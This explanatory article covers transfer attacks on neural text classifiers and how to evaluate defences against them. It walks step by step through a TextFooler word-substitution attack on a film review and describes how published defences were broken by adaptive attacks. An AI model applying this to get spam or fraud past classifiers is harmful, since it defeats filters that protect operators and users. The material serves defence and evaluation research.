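# Evaluating text-classifier defences against transfer attacks: what an effective defence must do

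## What is a transfer attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort news by topic or film reviews into positive and negative. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of examples that people have labelled. Given a new text, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. That score is the classifier's confidence in the label.

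An adversarial example is a text altered so that a classifier mislabels it, even though a human reader would still give it the original label. For instance, a spammer might reword an advertisement so that a spam filter lets it through and customers still understand it. In a transfer attack, the spammer finds wording that gets past their own classifier, then sends the reworded advertisement to someone else's filter.

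Researchers first studied adversarial examples in images, where an attacker can shift pixels by amounts nobody sees. Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues were among the first to formalise the idea for text, in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), with spam filtering, fake-news detection and sentiment analysis as their cases. A compact definition comes from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*. Let f be the classifier and c an imaginary oracle that always gives the correct label. A text x′, made from an original x by a small change, is adversarial when

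f(x) = c(x) = c(x′) ≠ f(x′).

The classifier labelled the original correctly, the true label has stayed the same, and the classifier now labels the altered text incorrectly. The second condition, c(x) = c(x′), is the hardest to guarantee, because no one has a function that gives the true label of every text. Researchers use rules about which words may change, and some also check the results with human readers. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. People misjudge unaltered reviews too, so that figure needs a baseline. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, measured one for their own attack. In one group of film reviews, paid workers correctly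 labelled 98% of the originals and 93% of the altered versions. So a small share of "adversarial" texts has probably changed meaning for people as well.

An attacker can change letters, words or whole sentences. A spelling checker undoes many letter changes, and a full paraphrase easily drifts in meaning, so much of the research concentrates on words. A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. For each word it needs a synonym set, the list of replacements that the attack allows. (Some defences use such lists too.)

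There are two common ways to build a synonym set. One is to look up synonyms in WordNet, a large lexical database of English. The other is to use word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space where words with related uses lie close together. But words with opposite meanings, such as "fast" and "slow", can also be neighbours, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. A correction called counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart and pulls synonyms together. Wang and colleagues then take the ten nearest words within a distance of 0.5 as a word's synonym set.

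Neither method takes the rest of the sentence into account. As a baseline for their own attack, Ren and colleagues replaced words with random WordNet synonyms, which changed "small love story" to "belittled honey taradiddle".

### An attack on one film review

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) present TextFooler, an attack that shows the usual procedure, in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. The classifier correctly labels one of the reviews they attacked as negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The review and its replacements are real, but the scores and the order of the words below are invented to show the arithmetic.

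The attacker first ranks the review's words by importance. They delete one word at a time, submit the shortened review and note how far the confidence in "negative" falls. If the confidence is 0.90 for the full review and 0.62 without "contrived", the importance of "contrived" is 0.28. If the confidence is 0.88 without "estranged", that word's importance is only 0.02. When deleting a word flips the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. The attacker drops function words such as "the" from the ranking because changing them would break the grammar.

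TextFooler then replaces words, starting with the most important. It collects up to 50 close neighbours of "contrived", keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that would change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate program that compares sentences. The attacker submits the review once with each remaining candidate. Say "engineered" lowers the confidence most, to 0.74. The label is still negative, so the attacker keeps that word and moves on to "situations". Replacing it with "circumstances" lowers the confidence to 0.58. Replacing "totally" with "fully" then lowers it to 0.45, which flips the label to positive and ends the search. If several candidates had flipped the label, TextFooler would have chosen the one closest in meaning to the original.

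The review now reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." Three of its twelve words have changed, but it is still clearly negative.

Much of TextFooler's effect comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to change. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a classifier described below, from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

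### From one classifier to another

Suppose the attacker trained this classifier themselves on a public collection of reviews, and the website they want to deceive runs a different one. They then post the altered review on the website.

The surrogate model is the classifier on which the attacker crafted the text, and the target model is the website's classifier, whether or not it is defended. This is a transfer attack because the attacker used the surrogate's scores to guide the search for the text and did not use the target's outputs. Running the same search against the website's classifier, by reading its gradients or querying it repeatedly, would have been a direct attack. Gradients are internal quantities that show how a small change in the input would change the output.

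A transfer attack is much less likely to fool the target than the surrogate, because the attacker stops changing a text as soon as the surrogate mislabels it, whether or not the target would too. Jin and colleagues took long film reviews that had been altered to fool an LSTM network and gave them to two other classifiers. A convolutional network still labelled 74.9% of them correctly, and BERT 87.9%, partly because of how the two models process text.

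None of those targets had a defence. Wang and colleagues test a defence by crafting texts on a normally trained surrogate and submitting them to a different model that has the defence.

### What the attacker may know

The literature usually divides attacks into two kinds by the attacker's access to the target. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines a white-box attacker as one with full access, including the model's architecture and gradients, and a black-box attacker as one who sees only the model's outputs. But papers use "black-box" for different levels of access, so it is safer to ask what the attacker can access. Alzantot and colleagues use the term for an attacker who queries the target hundreds of times and reads its confidence scores, while *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan,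 Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses it for transfer, where the attacker needs no queries to the target.

| | Direct attack by gradients | Direct attack by queries | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's architecture and parameters | Known | Unknown | Unknown, though the attacker may guess the architecture |
| Training data | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for the surrogate; similar data will do |
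| Target's outputs during crafting | All | Labels and scores, or labels only | None |

TextFooler's ranking step depends on small changes in the model's confidence when words are deleted. If the target returned only a label, most deletions would leave that label unchanged and nearly every word would seem equally unimportant, so TextFooler could not run directly against it without modification. It can run as usual against a surrogate, because the attacker owns that model and can read all its scores.

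The surrogate's training data can closely resemble the target's. In many experiments, both models are trained on the same public dataset, which favours the attacker. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, describe an attacker who first queries the target many times and trains a substitute model to copy its answers. Crafting adversarial examples on that substitute still counts as a transfer attack, but it requires queries to the target.

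An attacker may also know the defender's synonym list, which can differ from the attacker's own. Wang and Lin (2025) argue in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* that defenders should not count on knowing in advance how an attacker will generate synonyms. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can design the attack around it, for example by training a surrogate with the same defence. This is called an adaptive attack.

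### Why anyone would attack this way

Direct attacks are more reliable, so the reason to use a transfer attack is that it needs less access to the target classifier. Each trial deletion and each trial synonym in the walk-through was a separate query. For film reviews of about 20 words, TextFooler needed an average of 123 to 166 queries per text, depending on the classifier. For reviews of about 215 words, it averaged 524 against a convolutional network and 1,134 against BERT. Yuan and colleagues counted similar numbers for two other attacks, about 176 and 381 queries per news item.

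An operator can make it difficult to refine an attack by repeatedly querying the target. A website may charge for queries or cap them, and it can easily notice several hundred near-identical versions of one review from a single account. A spam filter may not return a score to the sender at all. With a surrogate model, the attacker does the trial and error on their own computer and sends the target one finished text.

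In their paper on synonym encoding, Wang and colleagues call transfer "a more realistic threat" for this kind of reason. Their argument about what an outsider could do with little access is hard to fault, but their experiments measure how well models withstand transferred texts, not how often real spammers or fraudsters work this way.

### The models, datasets and attacks in the experiments

Most of the evidence on word-level defences comes from a small cast of classifiers.

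- **Word-based CNN.** A convolutional neural network that slides filters over short runs of words, typically three to five at a time, and bases the label on the strongest matches.
- **LSTM.** A network that processes a text word by word and carries a running memory forward. A Bi-LSTM does this in both directions.
- **BERT.** A larger network of the transformer type, pre-trained on a great deal of general text and then adjusted to the task. The version in these experiments has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters.

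These models are all small compared with current language models, but they remained the standard models for testing for a long time. Wang and Lin still built their benchmark on BERT and its relatives in January 2025. They left out generative models because two they tried, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B, did worse on unaltered texts. That result covers only two small models from 2024 and does not extend to today's large models.

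Tokenisation splits a text into units before any of these networks can process it. The units may be whole words, as in the CNN and LSTM above, or single characters. BERT uses sub-words, so it may split a rare word into several pieces. A swap that changes one unit of the surrogate's input can therefore change several units of the target's.

Three datasets recur. AG News holds short news items in four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology), with 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing. IMDB holds 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, each labelled positive or negative. MR, for "movie reviews", uses the same two labels for single sentences of about 20 words. Published descriptions of the datasets sometimes disagree. Jin and colleagues give the average length of an AG News item as 43 words, while Ren and colleagues give 278.6, although every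 AG News example they print has fewer than 60. The lower figure is surely the correct word count. Length matters because an attacker has more places to make a change in a longer text.

Four attacks do most of the work in the experiments. TextFooler is one. The others search differently:

- **GSA**, the greedy search from Kuleshov and colleagues, makes at each step the replacement that most lowers the confidence in the correct label.
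- **PWWS**, from Ren and colleagues, finds the most damaging synonym for each word. It orders the words by that damage, weighted by how much the prediction changes when the word is masked as unknown.
- **GA**, the genetic algorithm from Alzantot and colleagues, keeps a population of 60 altered copies of the text. Over up to 20 rounds it combines words from the more successful copies and adds new substitutions.

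All four are strong as direct attacks. GA fooled an LSTM on 97% of the IMDB reviews that the model had labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. PWWS reduced a Bi-LSTM's accuracy on the same dataset to 2.0% by replacing only 3.4% of the words. Some of its replacements are only loose synonyms. In one review, it changed "funny as hell" to "laughable as hell". PWWS also swaps names and numbers for others of the same type, and in one case it changed a reviewer's mark of 1/10 to a 7.

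Attacks with the same name can differ in their details. Ren and colleagues' original PWWS draws on WordNet, but Wang and colleagues, in the synonym-encoding paper, run it with embedding neighbours so that every method uses the same list. Alzantot and colleagues use a language model to filter out GA's candidates that don't suit the context. Yuan and colleagues turn that filter off because it removes about 65% of the candidates, so the GA in their results is less constrained than the original.

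## What should a defence be required to do against transferred attacks?

Xiaosen Wang and colleagues designed two word-level defences and tested both on transferred texts. Synonym encoding replaces a word and its near-synonyms with the same code, so swapping one synonym for another should leave the classifier's input unchanged. ATFL is a form of adversarial training, in which the model learns to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training.

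In the synonym-encoding paper, Wang and colleagues say that a good defence must withstand direct attacks and also resist adversarial examples crafted on other models. They repeat this requirement almost word for word in the ATFL paper. They justify the second part in the synonym-encoding paper by saying that transfer is the more realistic threat, and in the ATFL paper by saying only that it is a serious concern in real-world applications. They do not argue either claim further.

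It is worth testing a defence against both direct and transferred attacks, because a model can pass either test and fail the other. If no text that the attacker may write can fool the target, then no text crafted on a surrogate can fool it either. But a direct attack is only a search, and it can fail even when such texts exist. For instance, a defence can make the model's gradients useless to the attacker while the model still mislabels texts that the attacker finds elsewhere, such as on a surrogate. Other models label transferred examples correctly but fail badly under direct attack.

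The requirement doesn't limit how much accuracy a defence may lose or specify which surrogates the attacker may use. In both papers, the transfer tests use only the AG News dataset and undefended surrogates. Other researchers disagree with the requirement itself. Some would drop the direct attacks, and others think that surviving transferred examples shows very little.

### Defending against transfer alone

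Operators can hinder direct attacks by keeping a model's parameters secret, withholding its scores and limiting queries. These measures don't stop an attacker who downloads somebody else's model, crafts an input on it and submits that input once. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang et al., 2023) therefore argues that operators should use all of these measures and also train the model to resist transferred attacks. It studies image classifiers, where the attacker may change every pixel by a small amount.

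Their threat model, the statement of what the attacker can and cannot do, makes three assumptions:

- The attacker has full access to every public model trained for the same task, and can use any of them as a surrogate.
- The attacker cannot train or adapt a model, because they lack the data or the skill, or because the attack would not repay the cost.
- The attacker can submit crafted inputs to the target, but cannot refine them by querying it many times.

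The last assumption suits a task such as malware detection, where one failed attempt may expose the attacker.

Sitawarin and colleagues describe transfer attacks as a zero-sum game. The attacker picks a public model and an attack algorithm, and the defender picks a model to deploy. The defender's payoff is that model's accuracy on the attacked images. In a small version, the attacker has four public models and one algorithm, and the defender has four models, each trained to resist adversarial examples from a different public model.

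Each defended model does best against the surrogate it was trained on, so a predictable defender is easy to beat. Suppose, with invented numbers, there were only two surrogates, and each defended model scored 95% against its own surrogate and 40% against the other. An attacker who knew which model the defender had chosen could keep the score to 40%. A defender who chose between the models by coin toss would average 67.5% whichever surrogate the attacker used. In the real game, with four defended models and four surrogates, the defender averages 73.0% when both sides randomise optimally.

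The defender can do better by training one model against all four attacks at once. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. Training then minimises the average, over the training images, of

L(f(x), y) + π₁L(f(x₁), y) + π₂L(f(x₂), y) + π₃L(f(x₃), y) + π₄L(f(x₄), y),

where x is the original image, y is its label, x₁ to x₄ are the versions crafted on the four public models, and each π is the probability that the attacker uses that model. With every π set to one quarter, the trained model scored 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against the four attacks. Even the lowest of these is 17 points better than the 73.0% from choosing among specialised models. There is no known efficient way to compute the best strategies in this larger game, so equal probabilities are a practical choice and may not be optimal.

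PubDef applies this idea at full scale. The defender trains on examples from three or four public models, picked to represent different training methods. Sitawarin and colleagues then tested the defence against 264 attacks, combining 24 public models with 11 algorithms, and reported its accuracy under the most damaging one. They compared it with the strongest adversarially trained model of the same architecture from a public leaderboard. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

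| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst transfer | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, worst transfer | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet, while adversarial training lost 11.0 and 17.4. PubDef was also fairly robust to attacks not used in its training. Including those attacks in the evaluation lowered its worst-case accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet.

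The case for defending against transfer attacks alone rests on those clean-accuracy figures. If an operator can already block direct attacks by other means, using a model that also resists them sacrifices a lot of clean accuracy for protection the operator may never need. PubDef lacks that protection, and Sitawarin and colleagues report that an attacker with full access to the model can reduce its accuracy to 0%. They add that a determined attacker with enough money could probably train a private surrogate and might get past the defence that way.

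### Transfer as one check among several

A second group of researchers starts from a long record of failed defences. Carlini and Wagner (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and none withstood an attacker who had full access and knew how the method worked. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr and colleagues found stronger attacks on all thirteen.

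One of the thirteen defences shows that a defence can withstand transferred examples and still fail against a direct attack. It keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps erratically and the gradients no longer guide an attacker. Its designers tested it with examples crafted on an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest attack available without access to the model. Tramèr and colleagues replied that such attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally if they started from different random values. They then attacked the defended model directly, averaging its gradient over 20,000 random perturbations so that the jumps cancelled out. This reduced accuracy under attack from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the basic version, and from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%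 for a version with adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the case that transfer attacks cannot disprove a claim of robustness below roughly 50%, because even the best ones usually succeed less than half the time. For example, a claim of 50% accuracy under attack survives a transfer attack that leaves the model at 60%, even if a better attack would have reduced it to 0%. The rule does not always hold, since the most damaging transfer attack in the PubDef experiments reduced undefended models to 0.0% accuracy. But it fits the word-substitution results so far. Undefended BERT still correctly labelled most of the long reviews that Jin and colleagues had altered to fool an LSTM, so a similar score from a defended model would not have shown that its defence worked.

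In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) start from Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, but should assume that attackers know the method. They apply this principle even where the attacker has no access to the model, so surviving attacks that ignore the defence is "necessary but not sufficient".

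They still recommend a transfer test, mainly as a check on the direct attacks. A transfer attack does not use the target's gradients, so a defence that only hides those gradients will not stop it. An attacker with full access to the target should do at least as well as one who works on a surrogate. If the transferred examples do better, the direct attack is flawed, and the defence's apparent robustness to it probably isn't real.

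*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) raises a sharper objection, which also applies to the word-level experiments. DEEPSEC compared defences for image classifiers by crafting examples on an undefended model and replaying them on the defended ones. Carlini compared this to testing one cipher with the exact pattern that breaks a different cipher. In his view, the results applied only to attackers who ignore the defence and never query the target. Wang and colleagues use the same design in their transfer tests, so the same limit applies to those results. They avoid another of Carlini's complaints, that DEEPSEC presented its results as attacks with full access, because they label their tests as transfer and report direct attacks separately.

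In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini counted more than 200 papers that proposed defences and judged that well over half already worked against an attacker restricted to existing algorithms. He argues that a new defence that only does the same has not advanced the field, whatever its score. That is a fair standard for research, but an operator choosing a spam filter may be content with a defence that is not new.

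### Where the disagreement lies

The two positions are closer than they look, because Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence's purpose decides how to test it. They say, for example, that a spam detector whose attacker has no direct access to the model needs a very different evaluation from one of a self-driving car's worst-case safety. They also hold that critics should judge a defence under the threat model its designers state. By that rule, PubDef's 0% accuracy against attackers with full access to the model does not refute the defence, because Sitawarin and colleagues never claimed it would withstand them.

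Researchers still disagree about how much a transfer attacker knows and can do. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot train a model. This may be reasonable for large image classifiers, but it is hard to justify for the text classifiers in these experiments, because anyone can use the AG News training items and a word-based CNN is a small network. Wang and colleagues trained every surrogate in their own tests. An attacker who can do that, and who knows which defence is used, can also build the defence into the surrogate.

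Kerckhoffs's principle applies to what attackers know about a defence. PubDef relies on keeping the model's parameters secret, which is a smaller secret than the method. Carlini and colleagues accept such secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Parameters only partly meet that standard. An operator can retrain the model at some cost, but an attacker allowed enough queries can train a substitute to copy its answers.

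A realistic transfer attacker against a text classifier knows how the defence works, has similar training data and can train a surrogate. They cannot see the target's parameters, and the operator decides how often they may query the target. Some requirements would hold for almost any transfer attacker, while others depend on these assumptions.

### Requirements that follow from the threat

The defence must preserve clean accuracy, because a classifier can be robust but useless. A program that labels every news item "sports" is perfectly robust, since no change of wording can alter its answer, but it would be right only 25% of the time on the AG News test set, which is split evenly among four classes. Real defences lose far less accuracy, but the loss can still be serious. Wang and colleagues found that interval bound propagation, a certified defence, reduced a CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB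 from 88.7% to 78.6%, or about 2,500 more mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews.

How much loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share p of all inputs comes from attackers. The defence costs c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones. If every mistake is equally bad, the defence reduces the total number of mistakes when

p × g > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (c + g).

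On ImageNet, PubDef lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises accuracy under attack by 63.0, so it improves overall accuracy once attackers send more than about 3% of the images. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 17.4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 36.2, so it improves overall accuracy only above about 32%. These thresholds are rough because they assume that every attacker uses the most damaging attack and that all errors matter equally, whereas letting a fraudulent message through may be worse than blocking an honest one. Even so, a few points of clean accuracy can decide whether a defence should be deployed.

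The defended model must also lose little accuracy on transferred texts, measured as the drop from its own accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same texts. This excludes a defence that performs well on ordinary text but still misclassifies transferred texts. The operator must decide how large a drop is acceptable, and no published threshold settles it.

The loss should be small for the strongest attack available, because a real attacker will not use an average one. Carlini criticises DEEPSEC for ranking defences by their average score across attacks, and Sitawarin and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the worst result across 264 attacks. The choice of attacks also matters. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, complain that image researchers often fail to compare transfer methods directly and fairly, which makes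 it hard to know which are strongest. Carlini and colleagues warn that running several nearly identical attacks adds little. In the synonym-encoding paper, GSA, PWWS and GA search in different ways, but all three use the model's confidence as a guide and choose synonyms from the same embedding space, so surviving them is weaker evidence than surviving three unrelated attacks.

A defended model must beat an undefended model of the same type on the same transferred texts, by more than chance would explain. If the examples transfer poorly, the undefended model will also score well, so a high score alone doesn't show that the defence helped. In the synonym-encoding paper, for example, normally trained BERT scored 92.5% on AG News items that GSA had altered to fool a CNN, while BERT with synonym encoding scored 90.5%. The gap is four texts out of 200 and could easily be chance, but it gives no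 sign that the defence helped. Wang and colleagues attribute BERT's scores to weak transfer.

### Requirements that depend on the attacker

The defence must work even when the attacker's surrogate is the closest copy they can build, including one with the same defence. Otherwise, it may work only because the attacker doesn't know about it. For transfer tests, Carlini and colleagues recommend a surrogate that is as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. They also suggest using the undefended version and an adversarially trained model as surrogates, and crafting examples that fool several surrogates at once.

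A defence can look much stronger against an attack that ignores it than against one that accounts for it. Another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke blends each incoming image with randomly chosen others and averages the model's answers. Under attacks that took no account of the blending, the model scored 42.5% without the defence and 63.4% with it. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending step in a direct attack, the score fell to 43.9%, reducing the defence's apparent gain from 20.9 points to 1.4.

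Sitawarin and colleagues would not impose this requirement in full, because the attacker they consider cannot train a surrogate. The requirement seems hard to avoid for synonym encoding, because the code for each word depends only on the vocabulary, the dataset and the word embeddings, not on the classifier. An attacker who uses the same public embeddings and the published settings could rebuild much of the encoder without querying the target. Experiments are needed to determine whether texts crafted on a surrogate with this rebuilt encoder transfer better.

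The attacker also chooses the synonyms, so the defence must work without knowing the attacker's list and cannot merely memorise a set of replacements. Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, a defender could reverse exactly the swaps that TextFooler tends to make, but the attacker would then only need a different thesaurus. Wang and colleagues give the defenders an advantage in both of their papers by building the synonym sets for attacks and defences from the same embeddings. The ATFL paper also takes its distance limit of 0.5 from the earlier work on synonym encoding.

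Designers may state which synonym set a defence is meant to withstand, but someone must then test it on replacements from outside that set that human readers still accept. Carlini and colleagues insist that a defence should state what changes it is meant to withstand, because otherwise nobody can test the claim. A certified defence also needs a stated list before there is anything to prove. But if an attacker succeeds with synonyms from outside the list, the operator is no better off, even though the designers' promise still holds.

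Finally, the defence must hold under direct attack if attackers can query the target. Wang and colleagues require this of every defence, while Sitawarin and colleagues leave it to the operator's other measures. Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef with an attack that makes random changes to a CIFAR-10 image and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the correct label. After 1,000 queries per image, PubDef's accuracy was 8.8%, against 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% that adversarial training reached with the same noise. But the noise also cut PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, so PubDef is robust with little loss of clean accuracy only if something else stops the queries.

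Returning labels without scores is not enough to stop attacks that query the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks using only the label can match gradient-based ones if they run long enough. On images, this may take more than 100,000 queries, which an operator has a good chance of noticing. Text attacks can need far fewer queries when scores are available. TextFooler averages fewer than 200 for a short review. An operator who returns scores and relies on a query cap would have to set the cap very low and recognise when one attacker is using many accounts.

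## How is robustness to transferred attacks measured?

In a transfer test, researchers use a surrogate model to craft altered texts, submit them to a target model and count the target's mistakes. The total they divide this count by to get a percentage varies between papers, so the same experiment can produce a figure of 20% or 40%.

### The measures and their denominators

Suppose there are N test texts. For each text, x is the original, y is its true label, and x′ is the version the attack produced on the surrogate model s. The target model is t, and "count" means the number of texts that meet the condition in brackets.

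- Clean accuracy = count(t(x) = y) / N
- Accuracy under attack = count(t(x′) = y) / N
- Attack success rate = count(t(x) = y and t(x′) ≠ y) / count(t(x) = y)
- Transfer rate = count(s(x) = y, s(x′) ≠ y and t(x′) ≠ y) / count(s(x) = y and s(x′) ≠ y)
- Base transfer rate = the transfer rate when s and t are two copies of one model, trained from different random starts

Both accuracies divide by the number of tested texts, so a text that the target mislabelled from the start normally lowers both. The attack success rate divides by only the number of texts that the target originally labelled correctly. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that differences in clean accuracy would otherwise distort the comparison. The transfer rate divides by the number of texts that fooled the surrogate, so it also excludes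 every text on which the attack failed at that stage.

Accuracy under attack is closest to what an operator would experience, while the transfer rate is more useful for studying how much two models' weaknesses overlap.

Papers on text attacks often report two further measures, the number of queries and the share of words replaced. In a direct attack, both tend to rise as the target becomes harder to fool. In a transfer attack, the attacker finishes the text using a surrogate before submitting it to the target, so both numbers describe only the surrogate and a defence on the target cannot change them.

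### A worked example: from a CNN to an LSTM

For the ATFL paper, Wang and colleagues drew 200 AG News items at random. An undefended CNN labelled 175 of them correctly (87.5%), and an undefended LSTM labelled 181 correctly (90.5%). Running PWWS directly against the CNN cut the number it labelled correctly to 75 (37.5%), so the attack turned 100 correct answers into errors. When Wang and colleagues gave the attack's output to the LSTM, it labelled 141 texts correctly (70.5%), a net loss of 40 correct answers.

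| Measure for the LSTM | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 141 / 200 | 70.5% |
| Drop in accuracy | 90.5 − 70.5 | 20 points |
| Attack success rate | 40 / 181 | 22.1% |
| Transfer rate | 40 / 100 | 40% |

The first two results follow directly from the published figures. Calculating the attack success rate also requires assuming that the new wording corrected none of the LSTM's earlier mistakes, because 40 is a net figure.

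The transfer rate assumes that all 40 losses came from the 100 texts that fooled the CNN, and that the LSTM had labelled all 100 correctly before the attack. The first assumption holds if the researchers submitted the original wording wherever PWWS had failed, but if they submitted its last unsuccessful attempt, some losses may have come from other texts. As for the second, the LSTM made 19 mistakes on the unaltered sample, and any that fell among the 100 would raise the transfer rate, to 59% at most. The true figure is probably nearer 40%, because models tend to fail on the same difficult texts, and the CNN had labelled all 100 correctly before the attack. Yuan and colleagues measured an average transfer rate of 34.3% from CNNs to LSTMs with PWWS on AG News, using WordNet synonyms and many versions of each network.

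Definitions of success rate also vary for direct attacks. PWWS fooled the CNN on 100 of the 175 texts it had labelled correctly, a success rate of 57.1%. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) divides by all the texts attempted, which would give 50% if the attacker attempted all 200. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports an "adversarial accuracy" equal to 100% minus the success rate. For this CNN that would be 42.9% or 50%, depending on the denominator, although the CNN labelled only 37.5% of the 200 texts correctly under attack.

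### Uncertainty about the sample

The synonym-encoding paper reports exactly the same PWWS results for these undefended networks, so it appears to use the same 200 texts. In that paper, Wang and colleagues describe the texts as 200 "correctly classified examples", but the ATFL paper reports a clean accuracy of 87.5% for the CNN on its sample. If the two papers did use the same sample, at least one of these descriptions must be wrong.

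The difference affects the calculated transfer rate. If both networks had started at 100% accuracy, PWWS would have fooled the CNN on 125 texts and the LSTM would have misclassified 59, giving a transfer rate of 47%. The ATFL figures are safer to use because that paper lists accuracy on the sample separately from accuracy on the full test set.

The synonym-encoding paper gives clean accuracy only for the full test set, where the LSTM scores 92.6%. Subtracting the LSTM's 70.5% accuracy under attack gives a drop of 22.1 points, but 2.1 of those points come from comparing different sets of texts. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack should always be measured on the same texts.

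Some researchers keep only the inputs that every model labels correctly before the attack, so that existing errors are not counted as successful attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for image models. However, this method removes the hardest inputs, which may be the easiest to attack, and hides any loss of clean accuracy caused by the defence. In the AG News sample, the CNN and the LSTM could both be correct on between 156 and 175 texts, and adding more models could only shrink that set.

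### Allowing for targets that are easy to fool

A high transfer rate may mean that two models share weaknesses, or only that the target is easy to fool. Yuan and colleagues correct for this with the base transfer rate. To measure it, they train a second copy of the target from a different random initialisation, craft adversarial texts on one copy and test how often those texts fool the other.

In their illustration, model A has a base transfer rate of 90% and model B one of 60%, meaning that each mislabels that share of the texts crafted on a near-identical model. Texts crafted on a third model, C, fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. Relative to the base rates, C is the better surrogate for attacking B, because it falls 10 points short of B's rate and 20 points short of A's, even though its texts fool A more often.

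Wang, Zheng and colleagues use a different baseline and divide by it instead of subtracting. Their normalised rate is the success rate of the transferred attack divided by that of a direct attack on the same target. For the LSTM above, the transferred attack succeeded on 22.1% of texts and direct PWWS on 66.9%, so the normalised rate is 33%. In the opposite direction, texts crafted on the LSTM fooled the CNN on only nine of the 175 it had classified correctly, or 5.1%, against 57.1% for direct PWWS, so the normalised rate is 9%. The CNN is almost as easy to fool directly as the LSTM, so its own robustness does not explain why so few texts transferred to it.

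Subtracting the transfer rate from the baseline can rank targets differently than dividing the transfer rate by the baseline. Suppose one target has a transfer rate of 60% against a baseline of 80%, and another has a rate of 15% against a baseline of 30%. The first has the larger gap in percentage points (20 versus 15), but the second has the lower transfer rate relative to its baseline (50% versus 75%). Papers should therefore report the raw rates as well.

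Neither correction is suitable for scoring a defence. If a defence makes the target harder to fool by any route, the baseline falls along with the transfer rate, so the correction removes some of the improvement the operator wanted. Division also becomes unstable when direct attacks rarely succeed, and impossible when they never do.

### When there is almost nothing to block

In a transfer test, a defence can recover at most the accuracy that the undefended model loses. The LSTM loses 20 points (40 texts) on adversarial texts made to fool the CNN, which is ample for telling a good defence from a poor one. The CNN loses only 4.5 points (nine texts) on those made to fool the LSTM.

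With BERT, a defence has even less room to improve accuracy. In the synonym-encoding paper, undefended BERT scored between 90.5% and 93.5% on texts that three attacks had generated using the other three networks. Wang and colleagues do not give its clean accuracy on the sample, but it was 94.6% on the full test set. If its clean accuracy on the sample was similar, a defence that blocked every transferred attack would have corrected between two and eight classifications out of 200.

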